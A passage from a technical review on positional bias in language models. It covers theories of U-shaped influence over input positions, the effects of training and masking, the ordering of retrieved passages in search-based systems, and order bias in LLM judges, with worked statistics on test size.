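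For very long inputs, the attention-only curve approaches (ln 1/*x*)ᴴ⁻¹/(*H* − 1)!, where *x* is the position as a fraction of the length. Chowdhury concludes that the middle is a "dead zone" whose influence is of order 1/(*H* − 1)!, but this describes the curve without residual connections, which remove most of the dip in the middle. With 24 layers and *α* at one half, the value at the midpoint is about 10⁻²⁶ with attention alone and about 10⁻⁴ with residual connections.

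The U-shaped curve in this model also differs from the one in the 2023 experiments. Influence falls until the second-to-last token and then jumps at the last. In a prompt with 20 passages and a question at the end, the last passage would have less influence than the middle ones. The model explains an advantage for the final token, but Liu and colleagues measured a recency effect for a whole passage before the question.

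### Influence before and after training

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. The test measured each token's influence by how much the model's output changed when that token's vector changed slightly. Influence was high at the start and end of the input and low in the middle, and the measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical one. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it can be this high even if the formula gets the depth of the dip wrong. Untrained GPT-2 models produced a curve of the same shape.

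A model with random weights has learned nothing, so training can't be the only source of a U-shaped influence curve. Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the trained version on 200 texts from Natural Questions. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and 1,000 times the lowest after it. Training also widened the peak at the end to cover the last 10 to 15 percent of the input, which is closer to the recency effect in the 2023 experiments. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, only the trained model's curve had extra spikes at the joins.

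Herasimchyk and colleagues tried to predict how the influence of input varies with its position in trained models. They let the weight of attention vary by layer, estimating it from the size of the attention output relative to the vector it is added to. They then multiplied the layers together and compared the predicted curve with measured influence in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using 256-token prompts from three collections of text.

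They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the input's length. Over the 30 combinations of model and text, attention alone gave a mean error of 0.62, because it put nearly all the influence on the first token. A fixed weight of one half was hardly better, at 0.60. The estimated weights reduced the error to 0.09, which is close to the smallest error the comparison can show, since two ways of measuring influence differed by 0.06.

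The fit was still good on inputs of 2,048 tokens, with errors from 0.04 to 0.16, but the advantage of estimated weights over a fixed weight nearly disappeared for some of the smaller models. The error for Bloom-7B, for example, was 0.14 with estimated weights and 0.15 with a fixed weight.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory on six of the models by multiplying the output of attention in every layer by 0.8 or 1.2. They predicted how influence would shift at the first and last 26 positions. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In Bloom-7B, weakening attention reduced the first 26 positions' share of influence by 0.7 percentage points, against a prediction of 1.2. This is better evidence than the fit because it shows that changing the balance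 between attention and the residual path shifts influence in the predicted direction.

In a third set of measurements, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tracked how much the vector at each position contributed to the next word, layer by layer (*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*). In four models, the advantage of recent positions grew with depth, while that of early positions peaked in the first layers. These results seem at first to contradict the work above, because Wu and colleagues hold that the pull towards the start should strengthen with depth.

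However, the two papers measure different things. Wu and colleagues trace influence back to the input tokens, while Rahimi and colleagues look at the vectors in a given layer. By the later layers, attention has already copied information from early tokens into the last vector. That vector can therefore be decisive in the final layer even if its information comes largely from the start of the input.

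Rahimi and colleagues also found that their curves hardly changed when they scrambled the words of the text, with correlations above 0.99, so the meaning of the text can't be what produces the curves. Their main tests used windows of only ten words. With 50-word windows, the dip in the middle was deeper.

### Two disagreements between the theories

Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues took their attention weights from trained models, so their curves can't separate the effect of the design from that of training. This criticism is fair for the five of their ten models that use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares. Removing the content from these models would also remove the position signal, so the researchers averaged the contributions of real attention over many texts. The resulting fits show that layer-by-layer measurements add up to the total, but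 they give less evidence about whether the design alone produces it. The other five models use ALiBi, a form of decay mask that subtracts a fixed penalty for distance. For these, the researchers removed everything that depends on the text and kept only the mask, the penalty and the estimated weights.

The two papers also disagree about positional encoding. Chowdhury argues that it does not contribute to the U-shape, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. Switching off rotary encoding in the untrained Qwen2-0.5B left the order of the influence values almost unchanged. Chowdhury therefore dismisses work on flattening positional encodings, including ALiBi, as a misunderstanding. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that any encoding that favours recent tokens shifts influence towards the end.

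Both can be right about rotary encoding, since training gives the vectors a direction and the rotation then has an effect. Du and colleagues' masking experiment suggests that the rotation does affect trained models, because accuracy fell when only the distance between evidence and question grew. Chowdhury's argument doesn't apply to ALiBi, whose penalty is the same for random and trained vectors and so affects a model even before training.

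The other dispute is about infinite depth. No real model has infinitely many layers, but the limit shows what happens as models get deeper. Chowdhury calls the U a "structural inevitability" of deep models. Yet by the paper's own formula, the route that skips attention in every layer has a weight of (1 − *α*)ᴴ, which approaches zero as the number of layers *H* grows. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that any fixed attention weight above zero leads to the same collapse onto the first token that Wu and colleagues found. They prove that the outcome depends on the sum of the attention weights over all layers. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence however deep the model is. If it grows without limit, the first token ends up with all the influence. They do not claim to know which case describes real models.

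They also show that a U is not inevitable at finite depth. In one of their examples, with three tokens, a causal mask and attention that meets all their conditions, the middle token has 84 percent of the influence. The mask and the residual connections still make a U likely under the kinds of attention that researchers have measured.

### Training as the source of the curve

The word-list experiment by Salvatore and colleagues suggested a rival account, that the dip is an adaptation to the mix of demands in training. On this view, a model trained on ordinary text becomes good at using both ends of its input because some predictions depend on the last few words and others depend on much earlier text.

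Salvatore and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary language modelling. The models saw a list of 64 random symbols, then a few consecutive symbols from the list, and had to continue the sequence. When the excerpts came equally from all parts of the list, or mostly from near its end, the models performed almost perfectly. When each trial had one excerpt of each kind, performance plotted against list position formed a clear U for both GPT-2 models and a shallow U for the larger Llama model.

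Wu and colleagues' experiments support this account more than their theorem does. They trained small networks to look up one of eight items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured the start, as the theorem predicts. The U-shaped pattern appeared only when the training examples had the right item in the first or last position. With the mask but no positional encoding, the networks could learn to favour the start but not the end. Wu and colleagues leave open whether natural language, which often puts important information first or last, has the same effect on large models.

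Both accounts involve attention sinks. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers that contained a strong sink on the first token. In models that had learned to recall whole lists, recall fell most at the start, and the advantage for early words disappeared. Performance hardly changed when the task was to recall only the last few words. Disrupting the sink lowered recall across the whole list in most cases, while disrupting attention to other positions lowered it only locally. The sink therefore seems to help a model use its entire input, so removing it as a defect could do harm.

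Some of the evidence from Salvatore and colleagues, however, doesn't favour the architectural theories. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, also recalled early words best. It has no stack of causal attention layers, so the route-counting argument doesn't apply to it. They attribute primacy to left-to-right processing in general, but the result means that a model can acquire primacy without the mechanism Wu and colleagues describe.

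Training can also make the dip shallower. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the perplexity of the model Hunyuan-A13B during further training on long texts. Perplexity is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. For inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, it was highest when the relevant sentence was 30 to 80 percent of the way through, but it fell substantially for those positions as training went on. Chowdhury found no such improvement in influence during ordinary training, but studied a far smaller model, and perplexity on the right answer is much more closely related to accuracy than influence is.

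The architecture appears to give a model a positional bias before training, and training then reduces or reshapes that bias depending on the data. We don't know how much of the dip in a given commercial model comes from architecture and how much from training, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model under different conditions.

### A model without a causal mask

If the causal mask produces the advantage for early text, a model without the mask shouldn't show that advantage. Diffusion language models offer a way to check this because they let every token attend to every other. They start with an answer made up of blanks and fill these in over several steps. In late 2025, *Masks Can Be Distracting* still described it as an open question whether these models have the same position effects as ordinary ones.

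*Prefilling-dLLM* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Dream-7B, on questions about a set of documents. The evidence was placed at ten evenly spaced positions, with 30 questions at each. The model had a training length of about 2,000 tokens. With inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, it answered every question correctly wherever the evidence was. At 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, it made more errors the further the evidence was from the answer, so accuracy was lowest when the evidence was at the start of the input and did not follow a U-shaped curve.

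The missing primacy effect fits the causal theories, as does Salvatore and colleagues' result for an encoder-decoder model. But Dream-7B differs from ordinary models in its training objective as well as its mask, so the comparison can't isolate the mask's effect. Unfamiliar distances between tokens may have caused the decline at greater lengths, since it appeared only at four or more times the training length, where Xiong and colleagues had to rescale the positional encoding.

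The model's attention fell off quickly with distance but had sharp peaks at a few tokens, such as those between segments. The largest peak accounted for 25 percent of the total. So a model can concentrate its attention on a few tokens even without a causal mask.

### Correcting attention to see if accuracy recovers

A more direct test is to remove the bias from a trained model and see whether accuracy improves. Hsieh and colleagues tried this in *Found in the Middle* (2024). According to Chowdhury's summary, they found a U-shaped component in attention that didn't depend on the content, and subtracting it helped models use the middle of the input significantly better. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traced the bias further back, to parts of the tokens' vectors whose values rise or fall steadily with position, and rescaled one of them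 to correct it. Both results suggest that biased attention causes some of the lost accuracy.

Another remedy from that period reorders the documents instead of changing the model's attention. Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed this method, called attention sorting, in 2023. A program measures how much attention each document receives when the model starts its answer, then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use information best. It repeats this process several times, which takes a lot of computation when inputs are long. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one pass would be enough after correcting for position bias. An automated research system designed and ran the study.

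For each prompt, the system estimated how attention varied with position from the documents that received little of it, since these were probably irrelevant. It used this curve to correct the scores and then sorted once. The test had 600 questions, each with one relevant document among about 166 and a prompt of about 28,000 tokens. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | Llama-2-7B (32K) | YaRN-Llama-2-7B (64K) |
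|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One pass | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One pass, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five passes | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For the first model, one ordinary pass already moved the relevant document almost to the end, so there was nothing left to correct. The second model strongly favoured recent text. Correction raised its score by nearly 9 points but closed only 37 percent of the gap between one pass and five. The true gain may be smaller, because the system chose its settings on the test questions.

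Tang and colleagues infer that repeated sorting does something beyond correcting for position, but the position effect itself could also explain the result. If the model barely attends to a distant document, the document's score may contain too little information for any correction to recover. The first pass can still move the document somewhat closer to the end, where the model attends to it more, so the next pass has a better signal. The experiment does show that, for this model and this way of estimating the bias, a single adjustment of the scores is not enough. Both models are also old, and neither reasons before it answers.

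### Influence is not accuracy

All three architectural theories predict influence, while the experiments in earlier sections measured accuracy. Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that one measures the other, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to future work.

Influence curves and accuracy can differ widely because influence curves are averages over ordinary text. Most words in the middle of a text have little bearing on the next word, so we would expect a low average there even from a model that uses its input well. Accuracy depends on the few cases in which a sentence in the middle contains the answer. A trained model can give such a sentence a lot of attention when it matches the question, even if the average for that position is low.

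Large recent models can therefore be almost equally accurate wherever the relevant information appears, even if text at the start and end of the input influences their output more than text in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues' main test used prompts of only about 190 words, and the models included Qwen2.5-72B. It would be surprising if a model of that size regularly overlooked a sentence in the middle of so short a text, yet the measured influence was broad and often U-shaped.

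The theories are more useful for predicting where a model is likely to fail when the content gives it little help, for example when all the passages resemble the question. A test would need to measure how both accuracy and influence vary with position on the same prompts, with easy and hard distractors. If the architectural account is right, accuracy should follow influence more closely as the distractors get harder.

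## Tests in search-based systems

The useful passage in search results usually appears among similar ones. In controlled tests, position mattered most when the other passages resembled the useful one, but the researchers chose where to put it. In a working system, its position depends on how the search program ranks it.

### Fifty passages instead of twenty

Liu and colleagues included a case study of a search-based system in their 2023 paper. They used the same question set and search program as in their main experiment, but put the top *k* passages into the prompt whether or not any of them contained the answer. They compared recall, or how often the search finds what is needed, with the share of questions the model answered correctly.

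Accuracy levelled off long before recall did. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant passages closer to the start, or retrieving fewer passages.

This looks like the lost-in-the-middle effect, but a longer list also adds distractors, and the questions that could benefit from passages 21 to 50 are unusual. The search program ranked the useful passage low for those questions, perhaps because its wording differs from the question's, and the model may have trouble recognising it for the same reason. GPT-3.5-Turbo could also answer many questions from training alone, so finding a useful passage further down the list often added nothing. The case study measures how much a developer gains from a longer list, but it can't show why the gain is so small.

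### Distractors in the favoured positions

A favoured position helps whatever passage is in it, including a misleading one. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used this to explain why position might matter less in practice. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

They first measured how misleading each irrelevant passage was. A model received the question and that one passage, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain an answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

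DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A passage with a score above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor and one below 0.2 as a weak distractor.

The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-7B by moving a single relevant passage through a list of weak distractors. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve and varied by up to five points. When they moved a hard distractor instead, its distracting effect was also U-shaped, at 36 to 44 percent near the ends and 28 to 34 percent in the middle.

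One question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The accepted answer was 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City. The passage with that answer was second of five. A hard distractor listed only the Summer Games, most recently Atlanta in 1996. The model answered 1996 when the distractor was fifth and 2002 when it was third.

Accuracy in percent with five passages, averaged over three question sets, was:

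| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In third place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In fifth place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Across the three positions that all the rows share, the distractor lowered the score by 6.1 points when it was third and 7.4 when it was fifth. Adding the distractor therefore had about five times as much effect as moving it between those two places.

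Hard distractors are common in real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues compared BM25, which matches words, with BGE, which compares embeddings, and ran each with and without a reranker, which re-sorts the first 25 results. The top ten results included a hard distractor for 51 percent of questions with BM25 alone and for 66 percent with BGE and the reranker. Better search found more relevant passages but also more misleading ones, mostly near the top of the ranking. A rule that moves the top results into the favoured positions will therefore move both kinds of passage there.

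### Five ways to order the same results

To test this, the researchers put the top five results into the prompt in different orders. In two of them, they used what the controlled tests had shown about each model. One put the highest-ranked passages where the model used relevant text best, and the other put them where distractors did the least harm. Accuracy in percent with BGE and the reranker was:

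| Model | No passages | Rank order | Reversed | Random | Best positions for relevant text | Least harmful positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of the orders differed significantly from a random one. The researchers repeated the test with ten passages and with the other search methods, for a total of 56 comparisons with random order. They report one significant difference, a gain of 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three such differences.

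The result is good evidence against spending much effort on clever ordering for these models, but weaker evidence that position hardly matters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.5 points lower in rank order than in random order, and even that gap was not statistically significant over 1,500 questions, so the test could easily have missed an effect of one or two points. The gap between that model's best and worst orders was 3.2 points, close to the 3.7-point spread in the controlled test with five passages and no hard distractor.

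The Llama models had shown little position effect in the controlled tests, so there was less for distractors to cancel. The largest could also answer most of the questions without search. Search raised its average accuracy by only two or three points, so the order of the passages could not make much difference. It is plausible that distractors cancel the position effect, but a direct test would remove the hard distractors from real search results and check whether the order then starts to matter.

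### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Even if the effects do cancel, they cancel only on average across questions. Moving the top results to a favoured position helps on questions where the right passage ranks first and hurts on questions where a distractor does. These gains and losses can balance even when many individual answers change.

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual questions. It gave small models five passages, including one with the answer, in prompts of under 1,000 tokens, and reordered the other four while keeping the answer passage in place. Across these reorderings, Llama-3-8B gave wrong answers on 51 percent of 1,000 questions when the answer passage was first, and on 84 percent when it was last. The measure seems to count a question if any tested order led to an error. This is a harsh standard because four passages can be arranged in 24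 orders, and some of the questions counted may fail in all of them.

The same paper gives an example of a steady average from Pos2Distill, an earlier method that trains a model to use all positions equally well. After this training, shuffling the passages lowered Llama-3-8B's average accuracy by less than one point on each of three question sets. But on one of those sets, with a different search program, reordering still produced errors on 30 to 73 percent of questions, depending on where the right passage was.

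Newer and larger models look steadier. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,891 questions. Each prompt held between 5 and 100 search results, in the original order, reversed or re-sorted by a reranker. For each question and number of results, they calculated

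order robustness = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the scores over the three orders)

They averaged this over all questions, and every model scored above 75 percent. On questions marked right or wrong, the formula gives 1 if all three orders have the same outcome and about 0.06 if one differs, so an average of 75 percent would mean that the outcome differed between orders on about 27 percent of questions. Most models may have done better than this minimum, and some of the differences will come from random token sampling rather than from the order.

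Cao and colleagues also measured whether answers were worse with search results than without them, and worse with more results than with fewer. Combined robustness on all three measures was lowest on customer support questions that needed long answers. It also fell for the GPT and Qwen models when the researchers turned thinking off or down, even on questions that a single passage could answer. Lower reasoning effort may therefore make answers less stable.

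Individual answers matter to a judge's user as well as the average. If a judge reads search results about each customer's case, changing the order of those results could change which cases it gets wrong, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

### How many questions an order test needs

Detecting a small difference in average accuracy takes many questions. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on 500 text-only questions. Accuracy was 62.0 percent with the right passage first, 59.2 percent with it in the middle and 55.6 percent with it at the end. The gap between first and last was 6.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 to 9.6, a margin of 3.2 points either way. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 50 questions would have given a margin of about 10 points, and a margin of one point would take roughly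 5,000 questions.

Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) started from this problem in *Lost in the Evidence?*, where they repeated earlier work on document order and prompt length. They found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation, and that small sets of questions could hide or exaggerate the effect of order.

A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose one order is truly 2 points better than another, and the two orders give different outcomes on 15 percent of questions, which is close to what the interval in *Lost at the End* implies. Repeating the test with fresh questions would then give:

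| Questions | Worse order comes out ahead | Better order leads by 8 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% of tests | 18% of tests |
| 500 | 11% of tests | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 1% of tests | practically never |

Two teams with 50 questions each could easily publish opposite conclusions about the same model.

Gabín and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating the number of questions. They repeatedly drew random subsets of several sizes and looked for a size that gave stable trends and was still practical to run. They then used the same fixed sets of questions for the later experiments. To copy the method, a tester could run 1,000 questions once in each order, then draw many subsets of 50, 100, 200 and so on, and record how often subsets of each size rank the orders the same way as the full set. Drawing the subsets requires no further model runs, and using a smaller set reduces the number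 of runs in every later test.

However, large subsets of one pool agree partly because they contain many of the same questions. If a tester repeatedly draws 400 questions from a pool of 500, the results will vary less than half as much as they would between independent sets of 400. The pool therefore needs to be several times larger than the subset. A stable trend can also be specific to the pool, so a set size chosen using trivia questions may be too small for contracts or customer complaints.

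### From known passages to searched ones

With the question sets fixed, Gabín and colleagues tested recent models in two settings. They first re-examined the lost-in-the-middle effect and other position effects using documents already known to be relevant, then let a search program choose the documents. The effects of order and prompt length depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model, and conclusions from the first setting did not always hold in the second. This partly agrees with the results of Cuconasu and colleagues, since the controlled tests were a poor guide to ordering real search results, but it is evidence against a general rule that order is unimportant.

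Even controlled tests with passages give conflicting results. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested four models with three types of distractor and found that the position effect depended on the type of distractor and the total number of documents. Switching search programs changes both the distractors and the ranking, so a developer who switches has to repeat the order test.

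Gabín and colleagues also re-examined a recent industry study and reached different results. They trace the discrepancies to evaluation choices, including too few questions and a reliance on language models as judges of the answers. Even a judge whose errors are random can distort such a comparison. If it marks a fraction *e* of both right and wrong answers incorrectly, then

measured difference = (1 − 2*e*) × true difference

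With an error rate of 10 percent, a 4-point advantage for one order looks like 3.2 points, which a small test is more likely to miss. Errors that favour a certain style of answer are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Many studies of search-based systems face this problem. Cuconasu and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to grade answers and to decide which passages were relevant. Cao and colleagues limited the risk on their short-answer questions by first searching the output for the accepted answer and asking three judges to vote only if it was missing.

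When a prompt lists search results in rank order, the first position holds the passage that the search program rated highest, so a model that favours it may be responding to the position or to a better match. *Lost at the End* separated the two by shuffling the results, and found that the model followed the position in the prompt. Yet on two sets of about 500 image questions each, no form of shuffling clearly improved accuracy over rank order, so developers may have no easy way to exploit a position effect even when it is real.

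### When the search misses the page

Realistic tests can compare the harm from badly used evidence with the harm from missing evidence, which a test that always supplies the answer can't do. *VELD-QA* (2026) made this comparison with questions about long documents. Each model answered once using only the pages it needed and once using the top three pages from a search.

For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy was 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with search than without it when the results included every needed page, and 35 to 39 points lower when they missed one. Both comparisons use the same questions with and without search, so harder questions can't easily explain the gap.

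Older models lost much more accuracy, even when the search had put every needed page in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower than it did with those pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. In 87 percent of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, so checking only the citations would not have caught them.

These results provide little evidence about position in long prompts, because three pages are too few to have much of a middle. They do suggest that, with the newest models, the first thing to check is whether the search finds the relevant text. If the airline gave its judge search results instead of the full 40,000-token transcript, it would need to know how often the search returns the voucher message before considering where in the prompt to put it.

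## Judges: order of the answers and length of the material

Even if the airline's judge has the full transcript, so no search can leave out the voucher message, the order and length of the texts can still lead it to the wrong verdict. It may favour whichever reply comes first or the longer reply, or it may miss the voucher message because the transcript is long. Each fault needs its own test. Swapping the two replies reveals order bias, but it doesn't change their lengths or the transcript, so a judge with either of the other faults can give the same wrong verdict both times.

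### Measuring order bias

Researchers noticed order bias soon after they began using language models as judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with documenting it in 2023. Zheng and colleagues confirmed it in the paper that made such judges popular, and Shi and colleagues compared many judges and tasks in 2024. Zheng and colleagues' remedy, judging each pair of answers in both orders, is still the most common.

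Recent papers use several measures:

- Position gap: accuracy with the right answer first, minus accuracy with it second.
- Flip rate after a swap: the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same position both times.
- Bias sensitivity rate: of the verdicts that are right when the better answer comes first, the share that become wrong when it comes second.
- Signed bias score: for two identical answers, the share of verdicts for the first minus the share for the second.

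These measures can give different results for the same judge. A judge that guesses has a flip rate of about 50 percent, but its position gap and signed score are near zero because guesses favour neither position. A judge that always picks the second answer has a flip rate of 100 percent, but its bias sensitivity rate cannot be calculated because none of its verdicts are right when the better answer comes first. The signed score can also miss a real preference if the judge is allowed to call a tie, because it is much easier to recognise that two answers are equally good when they are identical than when they differ.

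### Judges that lean towards one position

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, audited three judges of computer code. They used 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so the right verdict didn't depend on anyone's taste. The tasks were writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. The judges were two small open models and an OpenAI model that the paper calls only GPT. To save money, the researchers ran GPT only with the right answer first. They also ran each judge twice on the same prompt to see how often it repeated its verdict. All figures are percentages:

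| Judge | Task | Accuracy, right answer first | Accuracy, right answer second | Same verdict on a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Writing code | 67.5 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Repairing code | 74.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Writing tests | 58.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Writing code | 61.0 | 44.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Repairing code | 67.4 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Writing tests | 62.4 | 38.0 | 50.4 |
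| GPT | Writing code | 80.0 | – | 85.1 |
| GPT | Repairing code | 82.9 | – | 92.6 |
| GPT | Writing tests | 77.5 | – | 69.9 |

The two Qwen judges favour opposite positions, so a tester can't assume that a judge will prefer the first answer. On test writing, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averaged 50 percent accuracy over the two orders, no better than guessing. A tester who always put the right answer first would have reported 62 percent.

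Order mattered most when the judge had trouble telling the answers apart. On easy code-writing items, Qwen3-4B picked the correct answer about 91 percent of the time when it came first and 92 percent when it came second. On hard items, these figures were 40 and 52 percent. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44 percent of all items, and Zhao and colleagues excluded the rest when calculating its accuracy, so the figures for the two orders may cover somewhat different pairs.

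They also showed that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They left the code unchanged but added a note to the prompt describing the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. With this note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right on 92.6 percent of code-writing items when the first answer was correct and on 8.4 percent when it wasn't. Its average accuracy stayed near 50 percent, but it repeated its verdict 86 percent of the time, up from 59 percent without the note.

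JudgeBiasBench, a test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, covers larger models and ordinary answers. For order bias, it has 500 pairs from a collection of human preferences. Each judge first sees the answer that people preferred in first place, then in second place. The paper gives the first two columns below, and multiplying the first by the share of verdicts that survived the swap gives the third. All are percentages:

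| Judge | Right with the better answer first | Bias sensitivity rate | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.0 | 52.8 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4 | 45.8 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 30.0 | 60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6 | 9.6 | 72 |
| o4-mini | 79.6 | 9.1 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4 | 7.9 | 72 |

Qwen3-8B has the highest score in the first column only because the better answer was always in the position this judge tends to pick. It chose the better answer in both orders on fewer than half of the pairs.

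An inconsistent judge will change some verdicts from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so not every lost verdict is due to bias. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 21.5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 and 291, which lowered its accuracy by about 2 points. Most of Claude's changes therefore look more like inconsistency on closely matched answers than systematic bias.

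### Steady verdicts can be wrong

Both of these tests used fairly short answers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens, with expert verdicts on them. In two of their six datasets, the judge chooses between two texts. One dataset contains pieces of creative writing of about 3,500 tokens each, and the other contains medical reviews of about 4,800 tokens.

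Flip rates ranged from 10.6 to 78.7 percent on creative writing and from 21.1 to 55.6 percent on medical reviews, where GPT-5.2 had the highest rate. The medical review percentages are consistent with a sample of 90 pairs, and at that size 55.6 percent can't be distinguished from the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Chen and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders, which makes it possible to work out how often a steady verdict was right. When a judge contradicts itself, one of its two verdicts is right and the other wrong. So, if there are no ties or failed responses,

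average accuracy = share steady and right + ½ × flip rate

For creative writing, this gives the last two columns below, again in percent:

| Judge | Flip rate | Average accuracy | Steady and right | Steady and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3 | 63.9 | 53.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 29.7 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0 | 58.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 |
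| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 51.1 | 11.8 | 9.5 |

Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest flip rate, meaning its verdict changed least often when the two answers swapped places, but about 43 percent of its consistent verdicts disagreed with the human preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs, but almost three quarters of its consistent verdicts matched the human preference. Choosing a judge by flip rate alone would have favored Kimi-K2.6, even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also more accurate on average. Taste in writing varies, so some verdicts that disagreed with the human preference may be defensible.

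Thinking doesn't reliably reduce order bias. Zhou and colleagues found that the reasoning models among their judges were less sensitive to most biases. But for Qwen3-32B, thinking raised the flip rate from 16.0 to 21.3 percent on creative writing and from 21.1 to 37.8 percent on medical reviews.

### Judging both orders

To see what a company can do with flips, suppose the airline has 100 pairs of replies, each with one reply from version 1 of its assistant and one from version 2. It runs every pair in both orders, and 12 verdicts flip. Among the other 88 pairs, the judge prefers version 1 on 38 and version 2 on 50. Of the 12 flips, it picks the first reply both times on 9 pairs and the second reply both times on 3. The result depends on how the airline counts:

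| Method | Version 1 wins | Version 2 wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, version 1 always first | 47 | 53 | 0 |
| One order, version 2 always first | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| Both orders, flips count as ties | 38 | 50 | 12 |

With only one order, version 2 would have led by either 6 or 18 wins, depending on the arbitrary choice of order. With both orders, it leads by 12. This is still weak evidence that version 2 is better, because even if the two versions were equally good, 88 steady verdicts would split at least this unevenly in about a quarter of such tests.

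The flip rate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 20 percent for 12 flips in 100 pairs. The split of 9 to 3 suggests a preference for the first reply, but a judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time. If 5 verdicts change when the airline runs the same order twice, order probably accounts for only about 7 of the 12 flips.

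If one reply in each pair is better, each of the 12 flips includes one wrong verdict. At least 12 of the 200 verdicts are then wrong, so the judge's average accuracy is at most 94 percent.

The airline can count the flips as ties, ask a person to decide or bring in another judge. *NoeVera* (2026) brought in another judge when its two judges' scores were too far apart. Leaving the flipped pairs out is riskier, because they are mostly the close ones and the remaining pairs make the judge look more decisive than it is. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 44 of 48 cases for the main comparison and on 41 of 48 for a closer one. This fits the expectation that closer pairs flip more often, though the difference is only three cases.

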